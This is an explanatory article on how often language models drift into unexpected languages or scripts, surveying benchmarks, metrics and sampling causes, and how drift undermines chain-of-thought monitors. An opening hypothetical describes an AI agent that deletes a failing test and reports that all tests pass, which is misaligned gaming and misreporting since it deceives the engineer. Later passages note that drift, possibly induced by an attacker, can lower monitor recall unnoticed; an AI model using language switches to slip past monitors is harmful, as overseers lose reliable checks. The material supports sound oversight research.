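# Whether language models keep to the expected language and script, and what monitoring loses when they do not

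## What it means to control a model's language, and why overseers rely on it

Large language models write in many human languages, and the widely used ones can switch between them within a single reply. Language control is the ability of users and developers to determine which language and script (writing system) a model uses. The expected language is the one that the user, the operator or an automated checker assumes a text will be in. Language drift is any departure from the expected language or script. Drift is mostly a nuisance for users. It may be more serious for the people and programs that check models for dangerous behaviour, because they have to read the same text and may read only some languages well.

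Suppose an engineer at a payments company asks an AI agent, in English, to repair a billing program that fails one of its tests. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts. It begins by describing the fault in English, switches to Chinese to plan to delete the failing test and leave the program as it is, and then returns to English. The engineer receives a short English message saying that all tests pass. A safety classifier reads the reasoning and gives it a low risk score. The classifier may have handled the Chinese passage well, but the company cannot know because it has tested the classifier only on English.

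### How a model writes, and who reads the result

A language model generates text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. A multilingual model has one fixed vocabulary for all its languages. At each step, the model scores every token in this vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure draws one token and adds it to the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. English text stays English because English tokens receive nearly all the probability at each step, and no separate part of the process sets the language.

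How reliably a model stays in English depends partly on how its tokens are sampled. Sampling divides each token's score, z, by a setting called the temperature, T, before converting the scores to probabilities, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). If the best English token scores 2 points above the best Chinese one, it is about 7 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 1, and nearly 800 times as likely at 0.3. Longer texts also give the model more opportunities to drift. If every token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the wrong language, about 10% of 100-token texts would contain a stray token, as would more than 99% of 5,000-token texts. Real tokens are not independent, because a stray word becomes part of the text that the model continues.

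Developers can also control a model's language directly through constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens a model may produce. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes one form of this. In one mode, the researchers mask every token of one language, so the model has to write in the other. In a second mode, they force a switch of language at a chosen position. Masking suits pairs such as English and Chinese, which share few tokens, but would be harder with English and French.

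Reasoning models do much of their writing before the answer, in an explicit chain of thought called the reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives GPT-5 Thinking as an example. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and rewards strengthen whatever led to good results. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the reward typically depends on the final answer and shapes the trace only indirectly. If a Chinese phrase in the middle of English reasoning doesn't make the answer worse, this kind of training does nothing to remove it. The same paper warns that more such training could move traces away from legible English.

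A monitor is a person or a model that reads a system's outputs, actions or reasoning traces to detect misbehaviour. When it flags something, the operator can block the response, replace it with a safer one or send it for closer review. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly do this job, reading an agent's actions, its reasoning trace or both. A safety classifier has the narrower task of labelling prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. Operators often chain the two. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes such a chain for a coding model, in which a fast classifier first decides whether a text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower monitor, itself a reasoning model, decides how dangerous the text is. The monitor therefore never receives a cybersecurity text that the classifier fails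 to recognise.

Overseers read traces because some tasks are too long for a model to complete without writing down intermediate results, and because models tend to write out their working even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call these the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to run. It says the company has so far relied partly on the chain of thought to achieve monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term broadly, to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from all the available evidence, including its actions. In work on reasoning traces, it usually means, more narrowly, how well a monitor can detect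 relevant behaviour from the trace.

Language control can be at most one requirement of oversight. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. The trace must exist and be necessary for hard problems, it must be in readable human language, it must be faithful (reflect the computation that led to the answer), the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the trace must add something to watching the actions alone. They list language drift among the ways a trace can fail to be readable. A trace in flawless English can still be unfaithful, since a model may write a plausible justification for an answer it had already reached.

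Language control, which people exercise over a model, differs from chain-of-thought controllability. In this literature, controllability means a model's own ability to reshape or obscure its trace, for example when it knows that a monitor is reading. Davies and Bearman treat a rise in controllability as a likely precondition for deliberate concealment. Language control and controllability may still be connected, because a model that can obey an instruction to reason only in French has at least some of the ability that controllability tests measure.

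### What counts as drift

Language is distinct from script, but many automatic checks detect only the script. Hindi can be written in Latin letters, for example, and Indonesian and English share an alphabet. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Language Confusion Benchmark, which checks the language of final answers. When the expected language uses Latin script, the benchmark's word-level test counts a word as foreign only if it contains a character from outside that script. The test therefore catches a Russian word in a French sentence but misses an English one. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex has the same limitation, since it mentions non-English words in the model's reasoning but measures them by the share of tokens in non-Latin script. Scripts can also mix within a word. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces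 a Korean spelling of "Schwarzenegger" that switches to Latin letters halfway through. Such a word gives a language identification program, which automatically labels the language of a passage, little evidence to use.

Mixing languages is not always a mistake, since bilingual people routinely alternate between languages, which linguists call code-switching. Marchisio and colleagues use the term language confusion only for erroneous output in a language the user did not want, and they find it at three levels. A model asked something in Arabic may reply entirely in English, write some lines in Arabic and others in another language, or insert single foreign words into Arabic sentences. A test that counted every foreign word as an error would wrongly flag ordinary Japanese sentences that contain the English abbreviation "AI".

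Whether mixed language is a fault depends on what someone intended, which the text alone may not show. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes training data deliberately written in a mix of Korean and English, with names, quotations and key terms in Korean and the rest of the reasoning in English. In another model's trace, the same mixture might be a fault. Language changes also vary in scale. *x1* (2026), a paper on a model that adapts its thinking language to the question, distinguishes an explicit change of thinking language, which applies to the whole context, from sentence-level mixing within one line of reasoning.

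Sometimes the user names the language and sometimes the model has to infer it. An English request that ends with "Respond in French" calls for cross-lingual generation, where the answer should be in a different language from the instruction. More often, people write in their own language and assume that the reply will match. Prompts in two languages make the inference harder. Oh and colleagues give the example "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트?", in which the words for "warm-up set" are Korean. English is the matrix language, the one that supplies the grammar, and their human annotators expected an English answer. When the instruction is in one language and the attached document is in another, the expected language depends on the task. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article probably wants Korean, but someone who asks in Korean for corrections to an English draft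 wants the draft back in English. A model that answers that second request in Korean may know both languages well and have misjudged what the user meant, whereas a model that ignores "Respond in French" has failed to follow an instruction.

The final answer and the reasoning trace can also be in different languages. A user who asks for an answer in Spanish has not specified the language of the trace, and may never see the trace. In the billing program example, nothing was wrong with the final answer, so the model would have passed a test that checked only final answers. Such tests are therefore limited as evidence about traces.

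### Whose expectation counts

Someone has to decide which language a trace is expected to be in. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) choose the language of the prompt because they assume that the first person to check a model's output is the person who asked. They score each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether that person can follow the reasoning unaided, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. In one of their examples, the model is asked in English about the longest side of a right triangle and works out the answer correctly and completely in German. The trace scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

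The rule deliberately also gives a 0 to English reasoning in response to a Chinese prompt, because Emmons and colleagues regard an unexpected change of language as an anomaly that a monitor should flag. They concede that the rule may fail for translation tasks, or for a model that does most of its reasoning in one language whatever the question.

English is the obvious alternative standard. Korbak and colleagues describe the danger as drift from legible English, and a developer whose safety staff work in English may want every trace in English, whoever the user is. A third option is whichever language the monitor reads best, which depends on how it was trained and tested. For an American user of an American product, all three standards usually point to English. But suppose a hospital in Seoul uses a model whose monitor was validated only on English. A Korean trace would suit the doctor better,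 but the monitor might not read it reliably. The choice of language may also affect the quality of the work. The paper on language-mixed reasoning justifies its design on the grounds that a model reasoning in English about a Korean prompt risks mistranslating it, while a model trained mostly on English may reason less well in Korean. A figure for how often a model "drifts" is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the language the model was expected to use.

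### The dependence argument

The argument that oversight requires language control starts with how operators come to trust a monitor. They run it on examples whose correct labels they know and count its errors. Recall is the share of harmful examples it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are justified. OpenAI set the first-stage classifier for GPT-5.3-Codex to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content in a sample resembling ordinary traffic. The second-stage monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous user prompts and 88.8% of dangerous responses in a deliberately difficult set that experts labelled by hand.

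Such figures describe the test examples and texts like them, so a test on English examples gives the recall for English. The recall for Thai might be similar or much worse, and the operator cannot tell which from the English figure. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, in *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, describe the reliability of trace monitoring as largely unexplored beyond English.

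Drift then moves text out of the tested range without notice. The monitor still returns a score and the operator still reads it as though the old error rates applied. If a fraction d of the harmful text has drifted, the monitor's true recall is

(1 − d) × (recall in tested languages) + d × (recall in the others).

If a monitor has 90% recall in the tested languages and, in the worst case, zero elsewhere, its overall recall depends on how much harmful text drifts into other languages. If 2% drifts, overall recall falls to 88.2%, a drop an operator might never notice. If half drifts, it falls to 45%. The rate of drift in ordinary traffic can be a poor guide to the rate among harmful texts. Drift that is rare overall could still be frequent in the long, difficult traces where a monitor has most to look for, or an attacker could cause it deliberately.

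The argument shows only that the operator no longer knows the monitor's error rate, not that the monitor fails. It also depends on the language drift going unnoticed. A reliable language identifier could hold back a trace that switches to Chinese and send it to a translator or a second monitor, though this would take some time and money. Single foreign words and mixed scripts would be harder to catch.

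### A monitor that reads every language

The main objection is that the argument assumes a monitor that is competent in only some of the languages the model can write. If the monitor were competent in all of them, text could not drift outside its tested range, and oversight would not need language control, although users might still want it. Such a monitor is plausible, since many monitors are language models trained in many languages. The German solution to the triangle problem, for example, has a perfect coverage score and is illegible only to a reader without German, so a monitor that knew German would miss nothing. Emmons and colleagues accept the general point. They measure what a human can follow, treat the result as a lower bound, and leave the question of what AI monitors can read to later work.

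Defenders of control can answer that competence in every language would itself need testing, and that the amount of testing grows quickly with the number of languages. Fifteen languages make 105 possible pairs, before counting scripts or mixtures of three. Small, fast classifiers are also cheaper for the first pass over all traffic, but they may be less multilingual than the large models behind them. Where a human reviewer makes the final decision, the reviewer reads one or two languages and relies on translation for the rest.

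If monitors and classifiers make about the same number of errors in every language, the objection holds and language control mainly benefits users. If they make more errors in some languages, and models do drift into those languages, developers can either restrict the model to the languages they have tested or test and improve the monitor in more of them. The drawbacks of restricting the model depend on how much worse it reasons when confined to one language, and on whether the restriction changes what it writes down.

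## Benchmark tests of the language of final answers

Benchmarks supply most of the evidence on language drift in final answers. Researchers give a model a fixed set of prompts, use a program to label the language of each response, and report the share of responses in the expected language. The program can mislabel responses, so the score depends on its mistakes as well as the model's. When a model uses the wrong language in one response in a hundred, the program's error rate can easily be as large.

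### How programs identify a language

Language identification programs are small, fast text classifiers. fastText, which several of the studies below use, picks the most probable of 176 languages based on the words in a text and the short sequences of letters within them. A full sentence contains dozens of these sequences, so fastText usually identifies its language correctly. It is less reliable on a few words, because they contain far fewer sequences and because strings such as "no" and "OK" belong to several languages. Marchisio and colleagues, who built the Language Confusion Benchmark, split each response at its line breaks and run fastText only on lines of more than four words, so they don't detect shorter lines in the wrong language.

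The language of a single word is harder still to identify, and Marchisio and colleagues found no ready-made program that does it. Language models had F1 scores of only 79 to 86 for spotting word-level switches (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 100). The researchers considered this too low for automatic grading, so they wrote two simple rules instead. The first, for answers that should be in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean or Russian, searches for words from an English dictionary file. The second, for answers that should use the Latin alphabet, applies the character test described earlier, which identifies scripts by their ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. The first rule finds only English, so a Russian word in a Korean answer goes undetected.

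Marchisio and colleagues removed capitalised words from their list of English words, because many are names or acronyms, to reduce false alarms from borrowed words such as "AI" in a Japanese sentence. They also reviewed the prompts by hand and dropped questions about American parks, presidents and brands, whose answers would contain English names. For similar reasons they dropped requests for code, equations, lists, one-word answers and data formats such as HTML. This filtering makes the scores more trustworthy for ordinary prose, but it excludes code and structured text, which make up much of what an AI agent writes.

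Even so, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, decided against using the benchmark because they found that some of its remaining prompts call for natural code-switching and that its detector sometimes mislabels good answers. They tested translation instead, where a human reference shows what a normal answer looks like. They took English sentences with reference translations into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, and kept only those whose reference contains no Latin letters. They then counted any Latin letter in the model's translation as an error. This rule is a little strict, since a model may reasonably leave a name in Latin letters where the human translator spelled it out in Thai.

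Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, audited GlotLID, a language identification program that covers many rare languages. They tested it on ten labelled samples of text in each of 201 languages. GlotLID returned the exact reference label for 81.4% of the 2,010 samples, no label for 9.1%, and a different label for the remaining 9.5%. Some of the mismatches are harmless, because GlotLID and the reference collection sometimes divide dialects or scripts differently. Even so, a model that wrote perfectly in all 201 languages would score well below 100% on a test that relied on exact labels from GlotLID.

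### What the pass rates count

The main measures of the Language Confusion Benchmark treat each response as a pass or a fail. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of responses in which fastText finds no line in the wrong language. The word-level pass rate (WPR) leaves out the responses that failed at line level and gives the share of the rest that contain no stray word. Without this exclusion, one English line in an Arabic answer would usually count a second time as a word-level error. The third measure, the language confusion pass rate (LCPR), is the harmonic mean of the other two:

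LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

LCPR is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of the two rates it combines, which is useful when a model fails badly. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts entirely in English and one in faultless Arabic. Its WPR is 100%, because the only response left to check has no stray words, but its LCPR is about 2%.

For oversight, however, the harmonic mean of LPR and WPR is too high. Suppose that of 100 responses, 20 fail at line level and 4 of the other 80 contain a stray word. LPR is 80/100, or 0.80, WPR is 76/80, or 0.95, and their harmonic mean is 0.87. But a reviewer who knows only the expected language can read just the 76 clean responses in full, so an overseer needs LPR × WPR, which here is 0.76. The harmonic mean is never lower than this product.

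*TLPO* (2026), a paper on a training method against language confusion, reports the share of clean responses as the "response pass rate". Its test for a clean word checks only characters, so an entirely English reply to a French request would pass. The paper also uses the name "word pass rate" for a different quantity, the share of all words that are clean. If every answer were 100 words long and contained one stray word, this rate would be 99% even though no response was clean. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) similarly averages the share of wrong tokens or lines across responses. This kind of average can give the same result for a model that slips slightly in every answer and one that occasionally writes a whole answer in the wrong language. An overseer would want to treat these models differently, because a language identifier could catch the second one's failures much more easily.

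Pass rates ignore which languages appear in a faulty response and in what proportions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, propose a measure that includes this information, called Language Confusion Entropy. It starts from p, the share of lines or words in each language:

H = −Σ (1 − p) log p [over expected languages] − Σ p log p [over unexpected languages]

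Output entirely in a single expected language scores 0. If 90% of the lines are in German, as expected, and 10% are in Spanish, the score is 0.24 with natural logarithms. If the unexpected 10% is half Spanish and half French, the score rises to 0.31, because the formula gives extra weight to small shares spread over several languages. On the models of the original benchmark, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.83 between their line-level entropy and LPR, so the two measures order models similarly. Entropy helps to describe how a model drifts, but an operator cannot convert it into a number of readable responses. In the cross-lingual tests, Chen and colleagues also count the language of the instruction as expected, so if a model answers in English when an English prompt asks for French, the English text counts as expected.

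### The Language Confusion Benchmark and its 2024 results

The benchmark covers 15 languages, including English, German, Arabic, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. Its 2,600 monolingual prompts test whether a model answers in the language of the question. Examples include a German question about how to calculate the Gini index and a Spanish question about how to escape from a helicopter stuck in water. The 4,500 cross-lingual prompts are English requests for an answer in another language. They come from a set of machine-generated instructions, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and a set of complex prompts that annotators wrote for the benchmark. The complex prompts have a median length of 159 words, compared with 15 and 18 for the other two sets.

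Each response stops after at most 100 tokens, roughly a paragraph. The cap reduces the compute the test needs, but the score excludes drift that begins in a second paragraph. The cap also complicates comparisons between models. A model that splits text into smaller tokens writes less within the cap, so it has fewer chances to drift. Models that give short answers have a similar advantage.

These are some of the line-level pass rates that Marchisio and colleagues reported in 2024, in per cent:

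| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual | Complex cross-lingual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3 | 95.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 | 67.7 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 | 39.0 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |

The researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Command models, but OpenAI's models came close to Cohere's best.

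Llama 3 averaged 46.0%, but its results varied widely by language. It passed 98.3% of the Spanish prompts and none of the Korean ones, since it tended to reply in English. Its successor, Llama 3.1, passed all of the Korean prompts. Because one update could fix the problem, these figures are weak evidence of what language models in general can do, and they are now mainly of historical interest.

GPT-4o almost always answered a Korean question in Korean (the monolingual setting), but when an English prompt asked for another language (the cross-lingual setting), it failed about one time in thirteen. On complex prompts it failed more than one time in six. Marchisio and colleagues grouped the complex prompts by length and found no clear pattern, so they attribute the failures to complexity rather than length. Models also did better when a separate sentence requested the language, such as "Respond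 in French", than when the prompt named it in passing, as in "Write an essay in Korean". Command R passed about 85% of prompts of the first kind and 69% of the second.

Word-level errors lower these figures slightly. On the six languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, GPT-4o's cross-lingual WPR was 98.1% and its LPR averaged 92.6%. Multiplying them suggests that about 91% of those responses had no errors by the benchmark's standards, which don't treat stray words from languages other than English as errors.

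Some of the remaining errors may be fastText's mistakes rather than the models'. Eight of the twelve models averaged above 98% on monolingual prompts, and all eight scored lowest in Indonesian, between 92% and 97%. The eight models, which come from three companies, could share a weakness in Indonesian, or fastText could sometimes confuse Indonesian with Malay, which is very similar. The benchmark therefore can't separate models that score around 99%, and a rise from 98.9% to 99.3% may not reflect a real improvement.

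*Command A* (2025), the technical report on a later Cohere model, gives a cross-lingual LPR of 93.0% on the benchmark, so about one response in fourteen still failed. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) applies the same metric to prompts that include four worked examples in various languages. In that setting, it treats language confusion as a more fundamental measure than task performance.

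### Newer models and rarer languages

In widely used languages, more recent models make few errors that these tests can detect. In the translation test by Zhang and colleagues, 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's responses contained a stray Latin letter and 0.57% contained a stray Chinese or Japanese character. The corresponding figures were 0.50% and 0.04% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.35% and zero for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, where the researchers work, did worse, at 5.07% and 2.27%. These responses were translations of short passages, and if errors occurred at the same rate throughout a long document, a much larger share of documents would contain at least one.

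Models from 2026 still differ widely in how often they write in the requested language when that language has little written material online. Mukherjee and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 397B, GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick on long writing tasks in 141 languages, such as an email asking a former professor for career advice. They grouped the languages into six classes by resources, from class 0 (fewest) to class 5 (most), and used GlotLID to check whether each text was in the requested language. All five models reached the top of the scale in class 5 and had similar scores in classes 2 to 4. In class 0, Gemini wrote 89.3% of its texts in the requested language, Claude 86.8%, Qwen 76.5%, GPT-5.4 73.9% and Llama 69.6%.

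In the audit of GlotLID, the program gave the exact label to 90.0% of texts known to be in class 0 languages. Gemini's 89.3% is therefore about what a flawless writer would have scored, and most of Claude's shortfall could also be labelling error. GPT-5.4 and Llama scored too low for labelling error alone to explain. The comparison is rough, since the audit used different texts from the writing test and class 0 contains only 14 languages. But the best models of early 2026 may be close to the limit of what this test can measure even in class 0 languages, while others still drift in roughly one text out of six or more after allowing for GlotLID's errors.

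On shorter tasks, Mukherjee and colleagues told the models they could decline prompts they could not carry out. The models seldom declined, responding to at least 94% of prompts in most cases, and when they failed, they usually produced wrong or poor output. An operator therefore cannot count on a model to refuse when it cannot do a task.

Asking a model in advance which languages it supports doesn't work well either. The researchers asked this question in 20 different English wordings. GPT-5.4 named 187 languages at least once but only 28 every time, and Llama 4 Maverick's lists ranged from 1 language to 183. The researchers then asked for a sentence in each language a model had claimed and checked the results with GlotLID, which confirmed 134 of GPT-5.4's languages at least once and 25 every time. Models also denied supporting languages they could handle. GPT-5.4 translated a Tagalog sentence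 correctly after denying that it could write or speak the language, although the researchers' question had identified Tagalog only by a database code. An operator who wants to know which languages a monitor has to cover would do better to test the model's output.

Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate that ChatGPT replies in the wrong language over 40 million times a day. They apply GPT-4o's failure rate of at least 2% on the Language Confusion Benchmark to the more than 2 billion queries that ChatGPT receives each day. The estimate depends on ordinary traffic resembling the benchmark. Most users presumably write in one language and expect the reply in it. GPT-4o scored 98.9% in that setting, and some of the apparent failures there are probably errors by fastText. For users who mix languages, however, 2% is far too low.

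### Prompts that mix two languages

People who mix languages rarely specify which one the answer should be in. Oh and colleagues examined 335 Korean–English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and found that users named a language in only 45, often because they wanted a translation. Their benchmark, OLA, tests whether models can infer the expected language when the user doesn't name it.

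OLA has simple and complex prompts. A simple prompt is a question with noun phrases from the other language inserted, and the expected answer is in the question's main language. A complex prompt has an instruction in one language and a text in the other, and the expected language depends on the task. A summary should be in the instruction's language, and an edit should be in the text's language. Three native speakers of English and three of Korean judged which language they would expect, and the researchers kept only prompts or templates on which annotators agreed, leaving 537 simple prompts and 1,110 complex ones. For more than 90% of these prompts, the annotators considered a reply in the wrong language serious enough that they would at least specify the language next time.

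OLA's scoring is lenient. fastText labels the language of each sentence, and a response passes if most of its sentences are in the expected language. A response with several sentences in the wrong language can therefore pass OLA but fail the Language Confusion Benchmark. For editing tasks, GPT-4o first separates the edited text from remarks such as "Here is the revised draft", which may properly be in the other language.

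Even by this standard, the five models that Oh and colleagues tested passed only 60.9% to 85.8% of simple prompts and 57.9% to 68.0% of complex ones. When the researchers added an instruction that named the language, all five came close to 100%. The models can evidently write in both languages, so they must be failing to work out which one to use. A further test supports this. When told to choose a language first and then answer, the models often chose the wrong one, but over 92% of the responses were in the language the model had chosen.

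Most of the errors occurred when English was the matrix language. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro answered almost every simple prompt in Korean when Korean was the matrix language, but when it was English, they answered in English only 24.4% and 21.7% of the time. Qwen 2.5, an older and much smaller model, did so 75.2% of the time, so greater general ability does not protect against this failure. The results for other languages were similar or worse. With Chinese phrases embedded in English, GPT-5.1 passed 8.8% of prompts, compared with 99.3% when English phrases were embedded in Chinese. With Indonesian phrases embedded in English, it passed 16.9%. Indonesian and English share an alphabet, so a preference for the less common script cannot fully explain the errors. For these two extra tests, the researchers determined the expected language from the grammar of the prompts alone and did not ask annotators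 to confirm it.

Llama 3 answered Korean questions in English. GPT-5.1 makes the opposite error, answering English questions in Korean because they contain a few Korean words. This newer error is a bigger problem for developers whose reviewers read only English.

Oh and colleagues looked for features of the prompt that predict the language of the answer. English answers became more common as the share of Latin letters in the prompt rose, and Korean answers became more common as the share of Korean letters rose. Models were also significantly more likely to answer in the language of the prompt's last word, whatever its grammatical role, while the first word made no comparable difference. The researchers conclude that models rely on surface cues more than on grammar. These are correlations across existing prompts, and an experiment that changed only the last word would be more convincing. If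 they are right, a user who ends an English question with a Korean noun may get an unwanted Korean answer, and an attacker could use the same cue on purpose.

The models also inserted text from languages that appeared nowhere in the prompt. When Korean was the matrix language, these third-language intrusions affected whole sentences in 5.4% of cases on average and individual characters in 2.5%. In one example, OLMo 3.1 switched back and forth between Korean and Cyrillic letters within the Korean word for "colonialism". The intrusions came most often from Russian and Japanese. The count excludes Chinese because Korean writers sometimes use Chinese characters legitimately, so the true rate may be higher.

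Isolated intrusions hardly affect the scores on either benchmark. OLA's majority vote discards them, and the Language Confusion Benchmark's word rule checks Korean answers only for English. A simple check of Unicode ranges would catch Cyrillic letters in a Korean answer with almost no computation, but it would miss intrusions in the expected script, such as an Indonesian word in an English reply.

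### Conversations that change language

A user may also change language between messages. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, took 182 English conversations of 3 to 19 turns from an existing benchmark and translated them into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. They also made versions in which only the user's last message was in a different language from the rest. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each reply was in the language of that last message. The table gives the percentage of replies that were, averaged over the four languages. The last column repeats the switch back to English with a rule added to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model: "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message."

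| Model | From English to another language | From another language to English | To English, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3 | 73.8 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3 | 51.9 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Command R+ | 89.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

All five models usually followed when the user switched from English to another language. When the user switched back to English, GPT-5 followed in 95.1% of cases, but Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only 7.7% and Command R+ hardly ever did. The rule made no meaningful difference to any of the three models the researchers tested it on. Gemini 3 Pro was less likely to return to English in longer conversations. It did so in 82.4% of conversations with 3 to 5 turns and 60.9% of those with 11 or more.

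Kim and colleagues describe the split as a difference of policy, with GPT-5 following the language of the latest message and Claude Opus 4.5 keeping to the language of the conversation. They point out that the change of language had little effect on how well the models did the tasks, so the models that replied in German had understood the English message. Continuing in German is also defensible, because someone who has chatted in German for ten turns and then pastes in an English question may well want a German answer. The researchers did not ask users what they would prefer, so the study does not show how many of these replies were mistakes.

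The policy explanation does not fit all of the results, however. A model that kept to the language of the conversation would also have stayed in English when the user switched from English to Spanish, but Claude Opus 4.5 switched 96.1% of the time. It also followed 81.3% of switches from Spanish to Arabic but only 19.2% from Arabic to Spanish. When English and another language are both present, Claude Opus 4.5 may instead tend to choose the other language, as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did in OLA. Developers may have encouraged this to stop models from defaulting to English as Llama 3 did, or it may be a side effect of training. Neither study can show which.

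OpenAI's GPT-5 returned to English 95.1% of the time in Kim and colleagues' conversations, whereas GPT-5.1 answered only 24.4% of OLA's simple English prompts in English. The models are different versions, but differences in the prompts could account for much of the gap. The last message in Kim and colleagues' conversations was entirely in English, while OLA's prompts had Korean phrases inside the message. Both results would follow if a model gave most weight to the latest message and then favoured any other language in it.

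### Naming a language and stating a rule

The two studies tested different kinds of instruction, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. In OLA, Oh and colleagues explicitly named the language, as in "Respond in Korean", and this brought every model close to 100%. Kim and colleagues' instruction in the cross-turn study changed almost nothing. It stated a general rule, and the model had to work out from the conversation which language the rule required.

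Oh and colleagues also tried a rule telling the models to answer simple prompts in the matrix language, and its effects varied greatly between models. When the matrix language was English, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 21.7% to 96.5% and GPT-5.1 only from 24.4% to 41.5%, while Qwen 2.5 fell from 75.2% to 26.0%. The same five models had almost no difficulty when the instruction named the language. Identifying the matrix language of a mixed sentence requires some grammatical analysis, and a model that follows the rule but gets the analysis wrong will answer in the wrong language.

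That can't explain Claude Opus 4.5's 7.1%, because a message written entirely in English is easy to recognize as English. More likely, several turns of German or Arabic influenced the model more than a one-sentence rule in the system prompt. The obvious next experiment is to add "Respond in English" to the same conversations, in the system prompt in some and in the user's last message in others. If Claude Opus 4.5 then answered in English, the operator could simply add that instruction; otherwise, the operator would have to check the language of each answer after it was written.

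For now, an operator whose reviewers or monitors work in English has reason to explicitly ask for replies in English and to run a language identifier on them. The identifier would catch most of the failures that these benchmarks count, because a reply wholly in another language, such as German, is easy to recognise. The operator can also prepare for such replies, because they are nearly always in a language the user has already used. For example, a monitor tested on German would be ready for conversations in which the user switches from German back to English but the model still replies in German. Intrusions from a third language, such as a few characters of Russian, are harder to plan for, because nothing in the prompt predicts them and they are too short for fastText to label.

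## Experiments on why answers drift and what reduces it

A stray English word in a Chinese answer may have a different cause from an answer written wholly in English. Researchers have looked for these causes by changing models' token sampling, internal processing and training data. Several groups have used the results to develop fixes.

### How a stray word enters an answer

Marchisio and colleagues explain stray words as a side effect of random sampling. They generated answers with nucleus sampling, which takes the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, and draws one at random from this set (the nucleus). In their made-up example, a model continues "the quick brown". "Fox" has a score of 0.75, three other English words have scores between 0.20 and −0.30, and the Chinese word for fox has −0.20. With p at 0.75 and a temperature of 0.3, "fox"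 has 77.5% of the probability, so it is the only token in the nucleus and the model always writes it. At a temperature of 1, "fox" has only 36.5%, and the nucleus grows to four tokens, including the Chinese word, which the model draws about 16% of the time.

To see whether real switches happen this way, the researchers examined answers by the model Command R to 15 Chinese prompts. Five answers contained unwanted English, with a total of nine confusion points, the positions where the text switches to the wrong language. At each position they calculated the Shannon entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Entropy averaged 1.228 at the confusion points and 0.356 at the other 1,491 positions. The nucleus held an average of 3.56 tokens at the confusion points and 1.61 elsewhere.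 In one case the model drew the English word "called" although it was only the third most likely token, with a probability of 22%. Answers with and without English had almost the same average entropy, so the model's greater uncertainty was limited to particular positions.

Nine confusion points from one model in one language are a very small sample. Part of the difference is also built in, because a nucleus must contain at least two tokens to include both an English and a Chinese one. Changing the temperature is a better test because it alters the probabilities directly.

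Command R produced more stray words at higher temperatures. On monolingual prompts in six languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, its word-level pass rate was 97.2% at a temperature of 0, 94.2% at 0.7 and 86.5% at 1. At 1, Chinese and Japanese fell to about 75%, while Arabic stayed at 95.9%. Random sampling doesn't explain all the stray words, because nearly 3% of the answers still contained a stray English word at a temperature of 0, where the model always takes its most probable token (greedy decoding).

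Temperature had much less effect on whole lines in the wrong language. The monolingual line-level pass rate fell from 98.8% at temperature 0 to 96.8% at temperature 1. When English prompts asked for another language, it fell from 68.1% to 64.0%, so almost a third of those answers failed even without randomness. Lowering the temperature should therefore reduce stray words but leave about as many answers in the wrong language.

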